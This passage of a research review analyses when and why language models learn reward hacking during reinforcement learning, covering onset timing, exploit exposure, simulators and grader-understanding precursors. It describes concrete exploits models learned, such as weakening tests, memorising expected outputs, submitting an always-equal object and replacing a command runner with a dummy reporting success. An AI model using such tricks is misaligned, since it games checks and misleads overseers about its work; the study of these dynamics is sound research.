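| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 33 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 41 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 | 28 | 58 |

The GRPO version fits the rarer words better, although "Tuesday" took longer to spread than either version predicts, reaching 47.7% of stories by step 100. One reason may be that "Tuesday" doesn't fit naturally into a story about an ancient forest. As it spread, other words in the stories changed too, and "iron" became 20 percentage points more common. "Copper" caused almost no such changes.

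The low starting rates are also uncertain. The percentages for "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories. If the sample was that small, the true rate for "Tuesday" could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits spread slowly but are never rare enough to be safe. The words in the experiment weren't rare enough to support this, since even "Tuesday" would have appeared about once every five steps. A word with a true rate of one in 100,000 would have had about an 88% chance of never appearing in a 100-step run. The conclusion may well be right over a long enough run, but rarity offers some protection in a run of fixed length.

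One appearance is also far from enough to start rapid growth. Before Lyu and colleagues planted their patterns by fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced one of them 19 times in 174,760 answers, or about once every 36 steps at 256 rollouts per step. In the runs with planted patterns, the first pattern to spread had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time the team counted it as established.

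At the unplanted rate, collecting 234 rewards would take more than 8,000 steps, or somewhat fewer if the pattern became more common during training. It is therefore unsurprising that the unplanted runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps, and this doesn't mean the model would never have learned these exploits.

The planted runs also gave a way to predict which exploit spreads first. The team calculated each pattern's "exposure", the number of rewards it earns per step at the start, by multiplying the number of rollouts per step by how often the model produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest exposure spread first in all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, while the pattern the judge accepted most often spread first in only six.

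The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to a pattern's exposure. Both versions of the reweighting model predict a weaker effect of the starting rate. But exposure is a poor predictor of what happens later. In six runs, after the first pattern spread, another that the judge accepted more often also spread, as the reweighting rule predicts when two exploits earn different rewards.

### When honest work earns less

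The calculation also predicts that an exploit will spread faster on problems the model rarely solves honestly. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on their hard problems, which the base model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and never on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of all answers to hard problems and about 65% of answers to easy ones. One of these judges accepted a lone opening brace 63% of the time, much more often than the average answer to a hard problem but about as often as the average answer to an easy one.

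Prime Intellect found a more complicated pattern when it gave the same Llama model writing tasks with explicit rules, such as using no commas. Part of the reward was for following the rules and part was for including the word "silver", which the prompt didn't mention. The company varied how hard the first part was to earn:

| Reward for following the rules | How it behaved | Steps until half of answers had "silver" |
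|---|---|---|
| Only if the answer meets every rule | Stuck near zero | 38 |
| For the easiest rule only | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| If the answer meets any one rule | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose gradually | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose gradually | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the task was hopeless, but it also spread fairly quickly when the task was trivial. This was because "silver" earned a bonus on top of the task reward, so a model that already followed the rules perfectly could still gain by adding it. The rule that successful honest work slows an exploit down applies in the LeetCode environment, where a correct program already earns the full reward and cheating adds nothing.

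Under the ideal rule, a bonus should spread equally fast in every row because it always adds the same amount. If training divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, the bonus has the most influence when nothing else varies between rollouts. This matches the company's explanation that the two parts of the reward compete for influence over the update. The company therefore recommends tasks of moderate difficulty, but that advice applies mainly to exploits that add to the reward for honest work. With one run per setting, some differences in the table may also be due to chance.

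In another test, telling the model not to write about metals made "silver" spread sooner, after 41 steps instead of 64. The same happened with the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, at 53 steps instead of 66. By contrast, instructions not to cheat had delayed cheating in the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Golechha and colleagues. The instruction in this test named the topic but not the exploit, and mentioning metals may have made "silver" more likely from the start.

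An exploit can also reduce the reward a model earns for real quality. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built the flaw into the judge rather than the model. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, with another language model scoring the answers. They added a bonus of 0.5 if an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain layout. Six of the eight combinations of feature and task led to reward hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478.

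They compared these onsets with how often each feature occurred in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. The measure was an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers and below 1 if it is more common in poor ones:

| Task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
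| Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, a lower ratio was associated with a later onset. The reweighting rule predicts this, because a feature found mostly in poor answers loses part of its bonus through their lower scores. But six runs are too few to rule out other causes, and the features differed in how common they were at the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains why the other two combinations never led to hacking.

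After onset, the exploit spread quickly in five of the six runs, rising by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the layout feature. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the others. An exploit that the model often gets wrong earns less reward on average, so it should spread more slowly.

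### How rewards spread between problems

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested how well onset can be predicted before training starts. They collected 325 runs with Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Most used the LeetCode loophole, and the rest used problems where a program could earn the full reward by passing only the examples printed in the prompt. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated. For the LeetCode loophole, correct programs that came with a weakened test also counted as cheating.

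A model that cheated more often before training sometimes reached onset much later than one that cheated less. This shows that the starting rate does not determine onset by itself, but not that it has no effect, since two models can also differ in how often they solve the problems honestly. Even with the same starting model, other choices shifted the onset considerably:

- **Rollouts per problem.** Cheating took over sooner when the model sampled 32 or 64 rollouts per problem instead of 16.
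- **Order of problems.** Starting with easy problems brought onset earlier than many other orders did.
- **Learning rate.** The same starting model followed a very different course at a lower learning rate.

More rollouts per group make a rare exploit easier to find and should also help it become more common afterwards. When only one rollout in a group earns a reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. The larger group contains a rare exploit about four times as often, but each rollout has a quarter of the weight in the group's average. These two effects roughly cancel, so the larger advantage makes the average push towards the exploit about twice as strong per step.

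Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems is risky because it leaves the hard ones until later, when the model has already found an exploit and few honest solutions compete with it. This agrees with the growth calculation, in which an exploit spreads seven times as fast when honest work succeeds 30% of the time as when it succeeds 90%.

They built a simulator that follows the model's behaviour on each problem without running the network:

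1. Sample the starting model many times on each problem to estimate how often it answers correctly, cheats or fails in some other way.
2. For each simulated step, draw a random outcome for every rollout and calculate its advantage as GRPO would.
3. Use these advantages to update the odds of cheating and of answering correctly on every problem, including problems that were not in that step's batch.

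The updates in the last step depend on how strongly each problem influences the others, which the simulator estimates from a few real runs. Fitted to ten runs of the 0.6B model, it predicted the median onset for the 4B model under eight training plans with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of each plan to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%, so runs of the same plan varied widely. The simulator also had the advantage of averaging 100 simulated runs.

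One of the eight plans, which used a low learning rate, had zero error by both methods, probably because none of its runs reached onset. When a run doesn't reach onset, the team records its final step instead. Without that plan, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The team also used the simulator to choose four orders for the problems. Real training runs with these orders reached onset 96.6% later on average than runs with four standard orders.

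The reweighting rule in the sharpening view treats each prompt separately, but rewards for cheating on one problem can make cheating more likely on another where the base model almost never cheated. Sampling the base model on a single problem can therefore underestimate what training will bring out.

Some kinds of cheating seem to spread more easily than others. On the problems with printed examples, most programs that passed only the examples were ordinary failed attempts. Obvious memorising of the expected outputs was much rarer, yet memorising eventually dominated. In the simulator's most influential problem, the model's program returned the right number for each of the three examples and 0 for everything else.

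These influences are estimates fitted to the runs. Some of the behaviour may also not be cheating. The prompt asked for the "most minimalist" code that would pass the examples, and one of the three most influential programs only reversed the text it received, which could be an honest mistake.

Wong, Engels and Nanda saw a related effect when they used an error-free detector to remove every successful cheat from training. Cheating still rose slowly to 0.9% of answers. Training continued to reward correct programs that also replaced the test, which apparently made replacing the test more common in general.

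### Many exploits at once

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a much less successful attempt to produce cheating. The group created roughly 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier and with hints hidden in the problem description. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned these exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The group tried many versions of the training. In one typical run, measured cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent cheats were honest attempts with bugs that the tests had missed.

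This seems to conflict with the LeetCode result, where a smaller Qwen3 model learned to cheat in about 100 steps. The results probably differ because one exploit worked on every LeetCode problem. If the 256 rollouts in each step were divided equally among 26 verifiers, each verifier would score only about ten. An exploit with a starting rate of 0.1% would then be rewarded about once every 100 steps, compared with once every four steps if one verifier scored all 256. Rewards for one exploit could still make the others more common, but only if the model generalised between them.

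The group tested this kind of generalisation by fine-tuning models on examples of 13 exploits and testing them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model both found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS used them in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's low rate of unprompted exploits is also why its Qwen models learned so slowly from reinforcement learning.

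Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov (2026) succeeded with many exploits by using larger models. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of programming tasks with loopholes. They didn't tell the models about the loopholes, but they ordered the tasks to make early discovery easier. Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that runs system commands with a dummy that always reported success.

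In the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, GPT-OSS learned to cheat only when the prompt described the exploits, so its behaviour there was not a fixed property of the model. The tasks, the number of available loopholes and the order of training probably affect how soon a model first earns a reward by cheating. Kimi K2.5 started with a lower tendency to cheat and never found an exploit in one group of tasks, but its training settings may also have been worse.

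After training, both models cheated more in environments they had not seen before, including one where the task was to beat a strong chess program. But they often tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up if it failed, and in some environments they never looked for a loophole that would have been easy to find. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models mainly learned reusable tricks, with only a weak general tendency to seek reward.

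The sharpening view would predict a collection of tricks, provided that the untrained models occasionally used each trick or something close to it. The dummy command program is harder for this view to explain, because it combines ordinary skills, such as writing a script and replacing a file, in a way the untrained model may practically never have tried. As with the string functions and logic circuits, the skills may have come from pretraining while the combination emerged during reinforcement learning.

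### Predicting what the grader accepts

Cheating may also depend on something a model learns before the cheating becomes common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for such a precursor in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. They trained it on programming-contest problems, using a verifier with the same three kinds of weakness that Golechha and colleagues used. The model saw only the problem text.

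At regular points in training, they showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked three questions about each: whether the program solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass those tests without solving the task. Two other language models scored the replies. Each ability passed the team's threshold at a different time:

| Measure | Step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 27 |
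| Predicting whether the tests would accept it | 47 |
| Explaining how an exploit works | 103 |
| Cheating in at least 25% of rollouts | 164 |

The team also combined the three measures into a single score, the share of cheating programs for which the model answered all three questions well. This score helped predict later cheating. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of rollouts cheated, those with a high score averaged a cheating rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score.

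The order of events doesn't prove that the model needed to understand the grader before it could cheat. The thresholds measure different things, and an exploit has already been growing for some time when it reaches 25% of rollouts. The model may therefore have earned some rewards from exploits before it could explain them. In one example from the paper, a checkpoint at step 40 submitted an object that counts as equal to any answer, and its reasoning treated this as a correct solution. By step 140, its reasoning on the same problem described this as a way to pass the tests without solving the task.

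The prediction has a similar weakness. A checkpoint with a cheating rate of 4% is much closer to onset than one with a rate of 0.1%, but the comparison puts both in the group below 5%, so the score may partly reflect where a checkpoint falls within that range. The questions also give the model a lot of help. They include a statement that tests can be incomplete and a program that already contains the exploit, and explaining an exploit the model can see is easier than inventing one.

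Beigi and colleagues also switched to an accurate verifier at about step 180, when the model was cheating in 40% of rollouts. The cheating rate fell to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed verifier after 80 steps, cheating returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They take this as a sign that the accurate verifier suppressed the cheating without removing what the model had learned.

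A higher starting rate could by itself explain the faster return. In the GRPO version of the two-behaviour model, growing from 3% to 25% takes 8.7 units of time, while growing from 0.09% to 25% takes about 64, or 7.4 times as long. The observed times differ by a factor of 7.5. If the model first cheated in roughly one rollout in a thousand, as Qwen3-4B did on LeetCode, we would not need to assume that it understood the grader to explain the faster return.

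The team had more direct evidence that this understanding affects behaviour. When they removed the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities, the cheating rate fell by 26 percentage points, while the model's accuracy on ordinary programming questions fell only from 61% to 59%. However, removing the patterns also reduced the number of partly correct programs that passed the flawed tests, so the effect was not limited to cheating.

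It is hard to tell from the scores whether training amplified this understanding or created it. Honest models have a combined score of about 0.15, so they can explain exploits to some extent without any reward for cheating. A random reward returned the score to about that level. Training with the flawed verifier raised it to about 0.77, which seems to have made an existing ability more reliable. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached a score of only 0.10 and a cheating rate of 8%, while a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.62 and 48%. Training therefore seems to build on skills that the smaller model lacked.

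But an average of 0.15 could mean that the model occasionally explains each exploit, or that it explains a few reliably and the rest never. In the first case, training would amplify what the model can already do, and in the second it would extend that ability to new exploits. Asking the untrained model about each program several hundred times would distinguish the two cases, just as repeated sampling does for mathematics problems.
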